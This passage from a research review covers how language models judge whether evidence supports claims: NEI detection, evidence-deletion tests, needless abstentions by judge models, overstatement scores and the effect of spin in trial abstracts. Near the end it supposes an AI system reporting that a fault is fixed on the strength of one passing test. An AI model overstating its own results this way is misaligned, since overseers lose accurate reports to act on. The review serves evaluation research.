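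Many of the early NEI claims were too easy. For a database of crimes in Chicago, one claim was that the commander of a police district holds a law degree, which obviously has nothing to do with crime records. A better claim was that crimes in the district disproportionately involve tourists, because a model has to check what the database records about victims to reject it. The team scored how close each claim was to the database's contents and took the test's unrecorded and what-if claims only from the closest quarter.

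The test has about 1,000 claims, split equally among entailed, contradicted and not enough information. Of the 30 models tested, 17 scored below 55%. GPT-5-mini did best with 83%, followed by Claude Haiku 4.5 with 81% and Gemini 3 Flash with 80%. GPT-5-mini comes from the same family as the model that wrote the claims, which may have helped it.

Much of the gap between strong and weak models came from how they handled "not enough information" (NEI). GPT-5-mini almost never answered NEI when the database could settle the claim, but it gave another answer for 22% of the claims that the database couldn't settle. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 32%. Some small open models had the opposite problem. Qwen3 1.7B recognised 98% of the NEI claims, but only because it answered NEI almost every time. It recognised 6% of the entailed claims and 5% of the contradicted ones.

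Theologitis and colleagues also asked GPT-5-mini to judge the claims without the database. It scored 37%, close to the 33% expected from guessing, so models can't pass this test from memory. The commercial models tested were all small or inexpensive, and mostly from 2024 and 2025, so the strongest models of late 2026 would probably score higher.

### Deleting the evidence

Memory is a serious problem on FEVER. A model that labels the claim "Queen is a British rock band formed in London" as supported may have relied on the packet or on what it learned in training. To find out which, evaluators can delete the sentence that supports the claim and ask again. If nothing else in the packet supports the claim, the verdict should change to "not enough information" (NEI). A model that still answers "supported" has judged whether the claim is true, not whether the packet supports it.

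In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (2022), Atanasova and colleagues removed pieces of information from the evidence and compared models' verdicts with people's judgments of whether the rest was still enough. A model could err by keeping its verdict after losing something important, or by switching to "not enough information" (NEI) after losing something irrelevant. How well the models detected a gap depended on what was missing.

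The team kept the text fluent when removing the information, so that bad grammar would not reveal the gap. It published the examples as a dataset called SufficientFacts. According to *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022), training on pairs of complete and incomplete evidence made models better at both recognising insufficient evidence and judging claims.

*Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) runs a newer version of the test on LLMs. The model gives a verdict and cites the sentences behind it. The researchers then delete those sentences and ask again, for four rounds of deletions. All the claims start with enough evidence to support or refute them, so an ideal model would get them right at first and then switch to NEI. The table gives the results on FEVER.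 The last two columns show how much of its original accuracy each model kept, and lower is better.

| Model | Accuracy with all the evidence | Kept after one deletion | Kept after four deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 45% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 25% | 2% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 83% | 33% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 56% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96% | 89% | 89% |
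| Llama 3.1 8B, REAL | 96% | 1% | 0% |

Keeping a verdict after one deletion can be reasonable. A Wikipedia article might describe Queen as British in several places, so a model that cited one of them could fairly cite another in the next round. After four rounds this explanation is much weaker, yet Llama still had a third of its original accuracy.

On SciFact, the models mostly gave up their verdicts eventually. GPT-4o-mini kept 37% of its accuracy after one deletion but only 1% after four. Perhaps models are less likely to have memorised a specialised finding than a fact about a famous band, but abstracts are also short, so four rounds of deletions may leave very little text.

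Deng and colleagues also looked for signs of memory inside Llama. They compared its internal state just before it answered with its state when it had no evidence and had to answer from memory. On three of the four datasets, the state moved towards the no-evidence state as they removed the evidence. Some movement like this is expected in any model when its input loses evidence, so the deletion results are the stronger argument.

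### Training a model to depend on its evidence

The last row of the table shows the effect of REAL, the training method that Deng and colleagues propose. It is a form of fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model on examples of a task. Each claim appears in two versions, one with all its evidence and one without the sentences that settle it. The training minimises

L = −log P(l\*, E\* | c, S) − log P(NEI, ∅ | c, S∖E\*)

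where c is the claim, S is the full set of sentences, E\* is the set of sentences that settle the claim and l\* is the correct verdict. The first term is small when the model gives the correct verdict and cites the right sentences. The second is small when the model answers NEI and cites nothing (∅) after those sentences have gone.

This only works if E\* is complete. FEVER's annotators only had to mark enough evidence to settle a claim, not every relevant sentence. If a second sentence about Queen stayed in the text, training would penalize the model for a correct verdict. To reduce this risk, the team had three LLMs look for further evidence and added the sentences that at least two picked.

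REAL made Llama much more sensitive to missing evidence, including on three datasets it had not trained on. After one deletion, Llama kept less than 8% of its accuracy on each of those three. However, on one dataset of claims about climate change, Llama's accuracy was 75% with REAL and 84% with ordinary fine-tuning. On the other datasets, the two methods were within about a point of each other.

The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is less impressive than it looks, because the team left out all claims originally labeled NEI. The ordinary fine-tuned model never saw a training example in which NEI was the right answer, so it is unsurprising that it rarely gave that answer later. The 89% in the table does show that a developer who trains a judge only on claims with complete evidence may end up with a judge that hardly ever objects.

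Leaving out the NEI claims also means nobody has tested the REAL model on evidence that naturally falls just short. Deleting every sentence that settles a claim can leave a text that is plainly inadequate. Overstatement is more like a single missing detail, such as the "may" in "coffee may reduce headaches". The older experiments by Atanasova and colleagues come closer to that case.

The models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, which makes them old by late 2026. Pavlíček and colleagues, whose study includes the bacon claim, provide some newer evidence. They took 300 AVeriTeC claims, removed all the annotated evidence and left only passages written for other claims on similar topics. Qwen 3.5 9B still gave a definite verdict on 43 of the claims, and the 27B version on 21. Most of these verdicts matched the correct label (27 of the 43 and 17 of the 21), which is more than luck would explain.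 The models may have remembered the facts, and some of the remaining passages may also have happened to be relevant.

Requiring a quotation doesn't solve the problem. In another part of the study, two model calls proposed quotations for or against a claim, a program checked that the quotations were genuine, and a third call decided what they showed. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. The evidence packet contained an answer about an unrelated story, which had come from "a prank website called React 365". The first two calls quoted this as evidence against the claim. When the 9B model made the third call, it accepted the quotation as evidence against the claim, and the system labeled the claim refuted. When the 27B model made the third call, the system gave no verdict.

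### When the evidence is enough and the verdict is still wrong

A system that answers NEI too often may be searching badly or failing to use what it finds. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček and colleagues distinguished these causes by tracing each piece of evidence from the collection to the verdict. They used 293 claims, about a hundred each from FEVER, FEVER 2.0 and AVeriTeC, with Qwen 3.5 9B as the judge. To make searching easy, the main experiment used small collections containing only passages that annotators had marked.

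Searching was easy. The judge received complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had annotated evidence. The system still got 62 of the 228 wrong, and in 56 of those cases the judge had the complete evidence but gave a wrong verdict.

The most common of these errors was a needless NEI. The system labelled 34 claims as lacking evidence when it should have called them supported or refuted, and 33 of them had complete evidence in the packet. The judge itself returned NEI for 15 of those 33. For the other 18, it gave a different verdict, which the program that checks verdicts replaced with NEI.

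One FEVER claim is that Labor Day is incapable of honouring the contributions workers have made to the country's prosperity. The search found a sentence stating that the holiday honours exactly those contributions. In its written reasoning, the judge correctly concluded that the claim was refuted, and it marked the sentence as evidence against the claim. But it entered "supported" as the final verdict. The program then looked for a passage that the judge had marked as supporting the claim, found none, and had to change the verdict to "not enough information" (NEI). The judge had filled in one field wrongly, but someone who saw only the final answer would think that the system lacked evidence or had misread it.

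Five of the 18 overturned verdicts followed this pattern, and all five would have been correct if the system had worked them out from the judge's marks on the passages. A rule for claims about what somebody said overturned eight more verdicts, seven of which had been correct. Words such as "declared" triggered the rule, which made the model check who had made the statement and when. It was triggered by "35% of revenue goes to states" because "states" was mistaken for a verb. Across AVeriTeC, the checking program reduced correct verdicts from 71 to 65 out of 100.

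The 15 cases in which the judge itself declined are better evidence that models can require too much evidence. In one of them, the claim was that *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* is a horror film, and the evidence was that it is a science-fiction film. The annotators took this as a refutation, but the judge did not, with good reason, since a film can be both. In four others, the evidence showed that a story came from a satirical or fake news site. The annotators concluded that the story was false, but the judge declined on the grounds that the passages didn't cover the event itself. Another four needed a further step that the judge didn't take, such as dividing one number by another to check a percentage.

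In many of these cases the judge and the annotators agreed on the content of the evidence but differed over the linking assumption. "A story that began on a satirical site is false" is a sensible assumption for a fact-checker, but the packet doesn't include it. A developer could reduce such errors by telling the judge which assumptions it may use. The split between 15 and 18 comes directly from the saved replies, but the sorting of the 15 cases into types is tentative because Claude proposed it and no one checked it independently.

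These results are for one small model, on claims the team had also used while developing the system. When the team reran the main experiment with identical inputs, 20 of the 293 verdicts changed. To see whether other models behave the same way, the team gave the same packets to ten judges from eight model families. The share of supported or refuted claims that ended up as NEI ranged from 8% to 38%, and the judges themselves chose most of these abstentions. Qwen 3.5 9B had the lowest share, and the Qwen models with 27 and 122 billion parameters both abstained more. The team did not check that these packets were complete, so some of the abstentions may have been right.

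### Reluctance is not the same as skill

A judge that tends to avoid definite verdicts can easily seem good at recognising insufficient evidence. In the study of 300 AVeriTeC claims, every judge read the same packets, which included the annotated evidence. The table gives the number of correct verdicts for each label.

| Judge | Supported (of 105) | Refuted (of 105) | NEI (of 45) | Conflicting (of 45) |
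|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 72 | 74 | 33 | 7 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 44 | 73 | 38 | 1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44 | 76 | 36 | 1 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 19 | 38 | 42 | 0 |

Nemotron has the best NEI score but is the worst judge overall, so the NEI score alone is a poor basis for choosing a model. The 27B Qwen model gets five more NEI claims right than the 9B model but 28 fewer supported claims, often for reasons like the missing names in the bacon case.

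The sensitivity measure d′ separates a model's ability to detect missing evidence from its general tendency to answer NEI. The 9B model gave a verdict other than NEI on 203 of the 300 claims when the packet included the annotated evidence, and on 43 when it didn't. The 27B model did so on 146 and 21. These figures give a d′ of about 1.5 for the 9B model and 1.4 for the 27B model, so the two were about equally good at detecting that the evidence was missing, but the larger model answered NEI more often in both conditions.

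The set-up may partly explain this. Pavlíček and colleagues had developed their instructions with the 9B model, compressed all the models to save memory and switched off step-by-step reasoning. They also mention earlier work that suggests the opposite. Joren and colleagues (2025) studied question answering and called a context sufficient if it contained enough to answer the question. Large models tended to answer even when the context was insufficient, while small ones often abstained or answered incorrectly even when it was sufficient. So a model's size doesn't reliably predict which mistake it will make.

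All four judges were very bad at recognising conflicting evidence, and the best one got only 7 of the 45 claims right. To get these claims right, a judge has to recognise that one passage supports the claim, another counts against it, and neither settles the matter. In a 2025 competition on AVeriTeC, no system scored above 0.1 on either the conflicting or the NEI label. Those systems had to find their own evidence, which probably explains part of the failure on NEI, since judges given prepared packets do much better on that label. It can't be the main reason for the failure on conflicting evidence, because judges that are given the evidence also fail there. This is worrying for the detection of overstatement, because an author who leaves out an inconvenient finding makes a claim on which the evidence conflicts.

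### Abstaining on scientific and medical questions

In science and medicine, a wrong answer may do more harm than no answer, so some researchers let a system abstain when its confidence is low. They measure its coverage, the share of questions it answers, and its risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. If the confidence score helps predict which answers are wrong, risk should fall as coverage falls.

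In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) had an LLM break each claim or question into the conditions that must hold for it to be true. An NLI model then compared each condition with the evidence, and fixed rules combined the results. The team tested six LLMs, including GPT-5.2, and concluded that knowing when to abstain matters more than the choice of model.

The results only weakly support that conclusion. The same NLI model assessed the evidence every time, so the systems were bound to perform similarly. On SciFact they all scored about 40%. With the NLI model switched off, the system gave every claim the same default answer and scored 100%, so the test claims apparently all had the same label. Such a test can't show whether a system can tell sufficient evidence from insufficient.

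The second dataset, PubMedQA, contains yes-no-maybe questions about medical abstracts. Abdaljalil and colleagues report that risk fell sharply when the systems abstained often enough. But at 80% coverage, risk was slightly higher than at full coverage for all six systems. With GPT-4o-mini, it rose from 51.5% to 56%. One likely reason is that the confidence score depends only on the essential condition with the clearest evidence for or against it. If the evidence strongly supports one condition but doesn't address another, the score is still high, so the system is confident about near misses it should decline.

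The most recent commercial model in any of these studies is GPT-5.5, a major version behind OpenAI's best public model at the end of 2026. *Rethinking LLM Verification* (Ranjan, Tilaganji et al., 2026) asked it to judge nearly 4,000 answer options from medical multiple-choice questions as true, false or unknown. From its own knowledge, GPT-5.5 answered "unknown" for only 2% of the options and was wrong on about 10% of the rest. When it had to judge from a written chain of medical reasoning supplied with each question, it answered "unknown" for 3% and was wrong on 4% of the rest. It was less confident when it abstained, so the abstentions weren't random, but they were far too few to cover its errors. The study did not delete steps from the supplied reasoning, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 notices when the decisive step is missing.

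## Degree: measuring how far a claim goes beyond its evidence

Labels such as "neutral" and "not enough information" don't show how far a claim goes beyond its evidence. Wright (2022) argued in *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* that true-or-false verdicts miss the subtle ways science journalism changes findings, and that researchers should measure how the information changes. Such measures now exist for press releases and machine-learning papers, but it is often unclear whether they respond to the evidence or only to strong wording.

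### Press releases and the papers behind them

Wright and Augenstein (2021), in *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases*, compared the main conclusion of a health paper's abstract with that of its press release. They placed both on a four-step scale of causal strength. The examples in this table are invented.

| Step | Kind of statement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No relationship | "Coffee drinking was unrelated to headaches." |
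| 1 | Correlation | "Coffee drinkers reported fewer headaches." |
| 2 | Conditional causal claim | "Coffee may reduce headaches." |
| 3 | Direct causal claim | "Coffee reduces headaches." |

A press release exaggerates if its conclusion is on a higher step than the abstract's, and downplays the finding if it is on a lower one. The data were 663 pairs of press releases and abstracts that experts had rated for two earlier studies. The press release exaggerated in 144 pairs, downplayed the finding in 113, and matched the abstract in 406.

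The researchers automated the comparison in two ways, both with RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019. In the first, the model was given both conclusions and classified the pair as "exaggerates", "same" or "downplays". Its best macro-F1 was 0.47, compared with about 0.25 for always answering "same". In the second, the model placed each conclusion on the scale separately, and a simple rule compared the two steps. This method reached 0.61, but it had more training data, and the experts' labels came from the same kind of comparison. It could also misplace a conclusion and still get the direction right. For example, if an abstract reports a correlation and the press release claims a direct cause, the result is still "exaggerates" when the model labels the direct claim as conditional.

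The models had the most trouble with the top two steps. They often missed the difference between "may reduce" in one text and "reduces" in the other, whichever text made the stronger claim. They did best when both texts reported correlations or when the press release exaggerated a correlation, so they detected a change from "went together" to "causes" more easily than the loss of a "may". Chen, Chen and colleagues found a similar weakness five years later in much newer models.

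This test compares the wording of two texts without checking either against the evidence. If the abstract of the nurses' survey concluded "coffee reduces headaches", a press release that repeated the sentence would count as "same", although both texts would overstate the survey. The scale also measures only causal strength, so adding "greatly" to a claim on step 3 doesn't change its step, and neither does extending a step 1 correlation from 212 nurses to all nurses.

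### What the evidence allows

To find out which step the evidence allows, a judge has to work out which causal conclusions follow from it. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known early test of this, Corr2Cause, a set of 207,972 logic problems. Each problem lists which variables correlate and which are independent, rules out hidden variables, and gives a causal hypothesis. The hypothesis is valid only if it holds in every causal graph (a diagram with arrows from causes to effects) that fits the listed facts.

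Suppose that A and C each correlate with B, and consider the hypothesis "A directly causes B".

- If A and C are independent of each other, only one graph fits: A → B ← C. The hypothesis is valid.
- If A and C correlate, but become independent once we hold B fixed, three graphs fit: A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C. A causes B only in the first, so the hypothesis is invalid.

With only two variables, such as coffee and headaches, none of the test's causal hypotheses is valid, because a correlation between them is consistent with either one causing the other.

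About 19% of the hypotheses are valid. In 2023, GPT-4 had an F1 of 0.29 at identifying them. The best of the 17 models, a small one trained for natural language inference (NLI), had 0.33, and random guessing had 0.20. GPT-4's precision and recall imply that it accepted about 48% of the valid hypotheses and 32% of the invalid ones, a d′ of about 0.4, which means it could barely distinguish the two.

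Training on the problems raised the best model's F1 to 0.95. But its F1 fell to 0.55 when the researchers rephrased the hypotheses and to 0.68 when they renamed the variables, which suggests that the model had mostly learned the phrasing of the training problems. In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) got better results from five LLMs without this training by splitting each problem into fixed subquestions, one for each step of a standard algorithm for finding causal graphs. The gains persisted after rephrasing and renaming.

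These models are long out of date, and current ones probably do much better on such small puzzles. The design is still useful because nobody has prior beliefs about whether A causes B, so a model can't rely on general knowledge instead of the evidence.

CausalPitfalls is closer to real research. For it, Du, Chen and colleagues (*Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, 2025) generated 75 datasets of more than 500 rows each from causal structures they had chosen, so they knew the right answers. The datasets cover 15 kinds of difficulty, including Simpson's paradox. For example, a drug can seem to help patients overall but harm them within each age group. This can happen if younger patients are more likely both to take the drug and to recover.

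Each kind of difficulty has five questions with progressively fewer hints. Of the questions about the drug, the easiest identifies age as the factor to adjust for and asks whether Simpson's paradox is present. The hardest asks only whether the drug affects recovery. GPT-4o graded the answers against detailed rubrics. On a sample of 150 answers, its grades differed from those of three statistics students by an average of 11% of the available points.

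The best of the ten models, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 41% when it answered directly from the data and 43% when it could write and run code. Without code, it scored 61% on the easiest questions and 18% on the hardest. With code, it scored 33% on the hardest. The results on the hardest questions are more relevant because an overstated claim in a real paper comes without hints. They may understate the models' ability, though, because an answer can lose points for leaving out a step that only the easier questions ask for. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier.

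Du and colleagues also ran a small experiment that varied a misleading cue and the evidence separately. They made one dataset in which a drink improved health and another in which it harmed health, and called the drink either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash concluded that HealthPlus was beneficial and UltraSugar harmful, whatever the data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet concluded that the drink was beneficial in all four cases. Each model was right half the time, but none changed its conclusion when the data changed. This is a single example with old models, so it doesn't show how common the problem is, but the design would suit any test of overstatement.

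### Scoring overstatement from 0 to 1

RIGOURATE, the system that James and colleagues built for machine-learning papers, compares a claim directly with the evidence in the same paper and gives it a score for overstatement. It uses papers and peer reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS, two leading machine-learning conferences. The researchers made the dataset in four steps:

1. They collected 872 papers, keeping only those to which every reviewer had given the same overall score. This reduced the effect of individual reviewers' opinions, but it also removed the papers that reviewers disagreed about.
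2. Eight LLMs voted on which sentences in each abstract and introduction stated the authors' own claims. This gave 10,641 claims.
3. The LLMs picked out the passages, tables and figures in the rest of the paper that supported each claim. Only the five models that can read images judged the figures and tables.
4. The LLMs scored each claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). They did this once from the paper alone and again with each peer review as extra context. For the claims used in testing, the average of all these scores is the "correct" answer.

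Adding peer reviews, which were meant to bring in expert criticism, changed the scores little. It raised them by only 0.028 on average, and the scores with and without reviews had a correlation of 0.79. Low scores tended to rise and high scores to fall, which James and colleagues interpret as better calibration. But noisy scores tend to move towards the middle whenever anyone repeats the scoring, so part of this shift may have nothing to do with the reviews.

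James and colleagues then tested how closely other models could match these averages. Their main measure is the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC):

CCC = 2ρσₓσᵧ / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + (μₓ − μᵧ)²)

Here x stands for the model's scores and y for the correct ones, μ is a mean, σ is a standard deviation and ρ is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. A CCC of 1 means the two sets of scores are identical. Unlike ρ, the CCC falls if a model is consistently too harsh or too lenient. Suppose the correct scores for three claims are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and a model gives 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The model ranks the claims correctly but scores each one exactly 0.3 too high, so ρ is 1 while the CCC is only 0.37. A model that gave every claim the same score would have a CCC of zero.

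The table shows the main results. The average error is the typical distance between a model's score and the correct one.

| Model | Training on this task | CCC | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | 0.323 | 0.237 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 0.463 | 0.201 |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 0.493 | 0.204 |
| Ovis2-34B | None | 0.493 | 0.154 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Text only | 0.529 | 0.156 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Text and images | 0.578 | 0.153 |

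Training enabled a model with 8 billion parameters to outperform much larger ones, and it improved further when given images of the figures and tables. But even the best model's scores were off by 0.15 on average, so it could easily rank two claims with correct scores of 0.4 and 0.5 in the wrong order.

In real use, a system must also find the evidence before it can score a claim. *Can AI Validate Science?* (Javaji, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested six LLMs on finding the claims in papers and linking them to their evidence, and found significant limitations. The models linked scattered evidence better when they worked through the items one by one, but this took more computation. For RIGOURATE, the best search model's top 20 passages included 48% of the supporting passages on average. Some omissions are unavoidable, since a typical claim has more than 20 pieces of supporting evidence. But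 if the search misses the decisive result, a warranted claim will look overstated.

### One finding in four wordings

To show how the scores work, James and colleagues used a finding from an earlier paper by Chenghao Xiao, who also worked on RIGOURATE. Embeddings are the lists of numbers that language models use to represent words and sentences, and the paper found that a certain kind of training moves them towards the origin, the point where every number is zero. The team worded this finding in four ways and used its best trained model to score each version against the same evidence.

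| Wording | Score | The model's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Our observations suggest" that this movement is "one of several dynamics" | 0.1 | The evidence supports the claim |
| "We find" that the embeddings move towards the origin, with more areas "better defined" | 0.2 | The claim leaves out the conditions under which this happens |
| The analyses indicate "a consistent inward movement", which "clarifies under-represented regions" | 0.6 | The evidence shows a trend, but not that it is consistent or that it clarifies anything |
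| "We formally prove" that the embeddings "converge at the origin" | 0.85 | The evidence is experiments and plots, with no proof |

The order and the reasons are sensible, but a crude program that added points for strong words and subtracted them for hedges could produce the same order without reading any evidence. "Formally prove" deserves a high score if the paper contains no proof and a score near zero if it contains one. The case study uses the same evidence throughout, so it can't show whether the model would lower its score if the paper contained a proof.

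Across the whole dataset, claims with higher scores contained more words such as "guaranteed", "completely" and "exactly". This doesn't show whether the scores measure overstatement or only strong wording, because authors who overstate their results probably use such words more often.

### Do the scores depend on the evidence?

The CCC of 0.578 measures agreement with the average score from eight LLMs. If those LLMs judged claims mainly by their wording, a model trained on their scores would learn to do the same and still score well. The LLMs' instructions may have encouraged this by defining overclaiming as "rhetorical and linguistic inflation", although they also included comparing each claim with its evidence.

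James and colleagues checked that no single LLM dominated the scores. Leaving any one out changed a claim's average score by about 0.03 or less. This does not rule out a bias that all eight share, which is a real possibility because LLMs learn from similar text.

In the only direct check of the scores against human judgment, two people with PhD-level knowledge of computer science and machine learning each rated 30 claims with their evidence on a five-point scale. Agreement between the LLMs' scores and the people's ratings was 0.62 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is encouraging, but 30 claims are less than 0.3% of the dataset, and James and colleagues don't report how well the two people agreed with each other. The result also doesn't show that the LLMs used the evidence, because both the LLMs and the people may have reacted to strong wording.

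Two control experiments would help. The simpler is to train and test a model on the claims alone, as researchers did when they exposed the shortcuts in NLI datasets. If that model had a CCC of 0.55, the evidence would have added very little to the full model's 0.578. But a high score on this control wouldn't prove that the full model ignores the evidence, because boldly worded claims may be overstated more often.

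The more decisive control is to keep the claim and change the evidence. For the claims about nurses, a good judge's scores should follow this pattern:

| Claim | With the survey | With a large randomised trial that found a clear reduction |
|---|---|---|
| "Coffee may reduce headaches in nurses." | Low | Low |
| "Coffee reduces headaches in nurses." | High | Low |

A judge that reacts only to wording will give the second claim the same high score in both columns. The researchers could run this test on the embeddings example by adding a valid proof to the evidence and checking whether the score for "formally prove" drops from 0.85 to nearly zero.

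James and colleagues report neither control. They did train a "text-only" version of their model, but text-only here means without images, and such models still read the written evidence. They suggest that the good results of text-only models show that linguistic cues carry part of the signal, but these results can't separate the effect of a claim's wording from the effect of its evidence.

Other researchers have run similar controls on verdicts, but not on overstatement scores. Du and colleagues changed the data behind a drink's label, and Deng and colleagues deleted the sentences that settled a claim. In both experiments, some models kept their answer when the evidence no longer supported it. RIGOURATE may well do better, but its published results don't show this.

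### Measuring style and measuring support

In *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, Qiu, Chen and Li (2025) deliberately measured strong wording, to separate bold writing from strong results. For each of 8,485 papers submitted to ICLR, an LLM read the methods and results and wrote 30 new abstracts, each in the style of a different persona, such as a sleep-deprived PhD student. GPT-4o then compared the original abstract with each new one and chose which of the two made stronger claims.

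The researchers turned these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each text a strength π and sets the probability that text a is chosen over text b at πₐ / (πₐ + π_b). Each text's score is the logarithm of its π. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of human annotators on 88.4% of the 69 pairs of abstracts checked.

The comparisons gave a wide spread of scores. When Qiu and colleagues instead asked an LLM to read the abstract with the methods and results and rate the overclaiming from 1 to 10, most ratings were 2 or 3. Many real papers may overclaim only slightly, but ratings this close together help little in ranking them.

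However, a high score on the comparison measure means only that an abstract is bolder than most of the versions an LLM wrote from the same results. About two-thirds of the personas wrote more boldly than the original authors. If most of the 30 versions overstate the results, an abstract with an average score overstates them too. An abstract that reports a real breakthrough could also score high without overstating anything.

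In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) had LLMs write paragraphs about scientific topics from memory. They wanted to measure overclaiming but found no dedicated metric, so they measured how certain the wording was and how much probability the model had given to its own words. Models with extra training on scientific text used more certain wording than the general models they came from, but gave less probability to the words they chose. Neither measure compares a claim with evidence, and a paragraph that confidently states a well-established fact is not overclaiming. Certainty of wording also had almost no correlation with how many of a model's claims the researchers' tools could verify.

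*PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI peer reviewers, does compare claims with evidence. It used an LLM to check what reviewers wrote about a paper's novelty against the abstracts of earlier papers. Each statement got a score from −2 (contradicted) to +2 (fully supported), and each review's score was the average for its statements, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Human reviewers scored 0.80, and one of the five AI systems did better. The average can hide serious errors, because a review with one fully supported statement and one contradicted statement gets 0.5, the same as a review whose statements all score 0. The scale also measures how well earlier papers support a statement, not how far the statement exaggerates, so a modest but false statement could score −2.

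The full WarrantScore, which Mori and colleagues designed for peer reviews, multiplies the average plausibility of a review's linking assumptions by the review's length. On the set of 50 reviews, its correlation with human ratings was 0.82, but length alone reached 0.77, and length multiplied by random plausibility ratings reached 0.79. When the team padded the reviews with summaries of the reviews' own content, the average WarrantScore rose from 105 to 175. Average plausibility rose only from 0.26 to 0.27, so it is the better measure of support.

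Even that part handles the most overstated claims badly. If the system rejects three linking assumptions for a claim, it stops and gives the claim full marks, on the grounds that the reviewer did offer some evidence. But a claim that goes far beyond its evidence may have no acceptable linking assumption, so it could score higher than a sound claim whose assumption the system rated as merely plausible.

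## Recognising overstatement and being swayed by it

In most of the tests so far, a model is asked directly whether some evidence supports a claim. People ordinarily ask for something else, such as a summary of a paper, advice on a treatment, or a decision about whether to release some software. A model can be good at spotting overstatement when asked to and still take overstated claims at face value in these other tasks.

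An overseer needs a model that can recognise overstatement and avoid being swayed by it. In the earlier example, an AI system reports that a fault is fixed when its log shows only one passing test. Suppose a manager asks a second model whether the software can go out today. If the second model treats the fault as fixed, its advice is unsound, and the manager gets no hint that the report was overstated. Asking the model to check for overstatement first might help, but only if it then uses what it found in its advice.

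### Spin in cancer trials

Medical researchers call reporting "spin" when it makes a treatment look better than the trial's results justify. Manual audits cited in *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) found spin in 47% to 71% of the abstracts of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis, depending on the field.

The main evidence on whether spin sways models is *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which tested 22 LLMs on 30 pairs of abstracts. Isabelle Boutron and colleagues made these pairs in 2014 for a study of human experts. They chose cancer trials that found no statistically significant effect on any primary outcome (the result a trial mainly sets out to measure) but whose abstracts still made the treatment sound beneficial. They rewrote each abstract without the spin, keeping it within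 25 words of the original length. In both versions, they replaced the treatments' names with labels such as "treatment A" and "comparator B" so that readers couldn't rely on what they already knew about the drugs.

Yun and colleagues first asked each model whether an abstract contained spin. The models were right 67% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, at 97%, while a few models gave the same answer for every abstract.

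In separate requests, the models rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. The researchers measured the effect of spin on each model's ratings with a simple regression:

rating = β₀ + β₁ × spin

Spin is 1 for a spun abstract and 0 for a rewritten one, so β₁ is the average rating with spin minus the average rating without it. For the human experts, β₁ was 0.71 points. It was higher for all 22 models, averaging 3.38 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had identified nearly every spun abstract, was still more affected than the experts.

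The experts rated the spun trials as less rigorous than the rewritten ones but thought the treatments in them more beneficial, so people too can doubt a text and still be swayed by it.

The models also carried the spin over when they summarised the abstracts in language for a ten-year-old. Three LLMs rated the treatments from these summaries and scored them 2.5 to 4.3 points higher on average when the original abstract was spun. The size of the gap depended more on which model rated the summary than on which model wrote it. No lay readers rated the summaries.

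### One abstract in two versions

One pair of abstracts describes a trial of treatment A against comparator B in 400 women with advanced breast cancer. The primary outcome was the time until the cancer progressed. The hazard ratio was 0.92, which means the cancer progressed at an 8% lower rate with A than with B. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.74 to 1.14, so the data are compatible with anything from a 26% lower rate to a 14% higher one.

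The spun abstract reports that A "was as effective as" B and concludes that it was "at least as effective". But failing to find a difference between two treatments doesn't show that they are equally good. To show that A is no worse, researchers must decide in advance how much worse would be acceptable, then check that the whole interval stays within that margin. The interval here extends to a rate 14% higher, so the result would pass with a margin of 25% but fail with one of 10%. The abstract doesn't mention a margin, so it gives readers no basis for concluding that A was as effective as B.

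The rewritten abstract states that A "was not more effective than" B. This is more cautious about the treatment, but taken literally it also overstates the evidence, because an advantage of up to 26% remains possible. "The trial did not show that A was more effective" would be accurate. If a model rates the treatment much lower after reading the rewrite, part of the drop may therefore be due to this overstatement in the other direction.

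The two versions also contain different evidence. The rewrite adds deaths (35.4% with A and 33.5% with B) and the time until treatment failed, which didn't differ significantly. It leaves out two results that favour A, a higher share of patients with some clinical benefit and a median response of 19.0 months against 10.8. Even a reader who ignored the wording should therefore rate A somewhat lower after reading the rewrite.

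So part of the 3.38-point gap may be a proper response to the evidence, but the study can't show how much. The experts' ratings of the same pairs moved much less, which suggests that the models overreacted. But the experts may have reacted too little, since nobody knows what the right ratings would have been. A cleaner test would keep every figure and change only the wording, which is the aim of later experiments with reworded papers.

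### Warning the model

Yun and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the effect. In the first, they told the model whether the abstract contained spin, using either the correct label or the model's own earlier answer. In the second, they used a single request to ask the model to decide whether there was spin and then rate the treatment.

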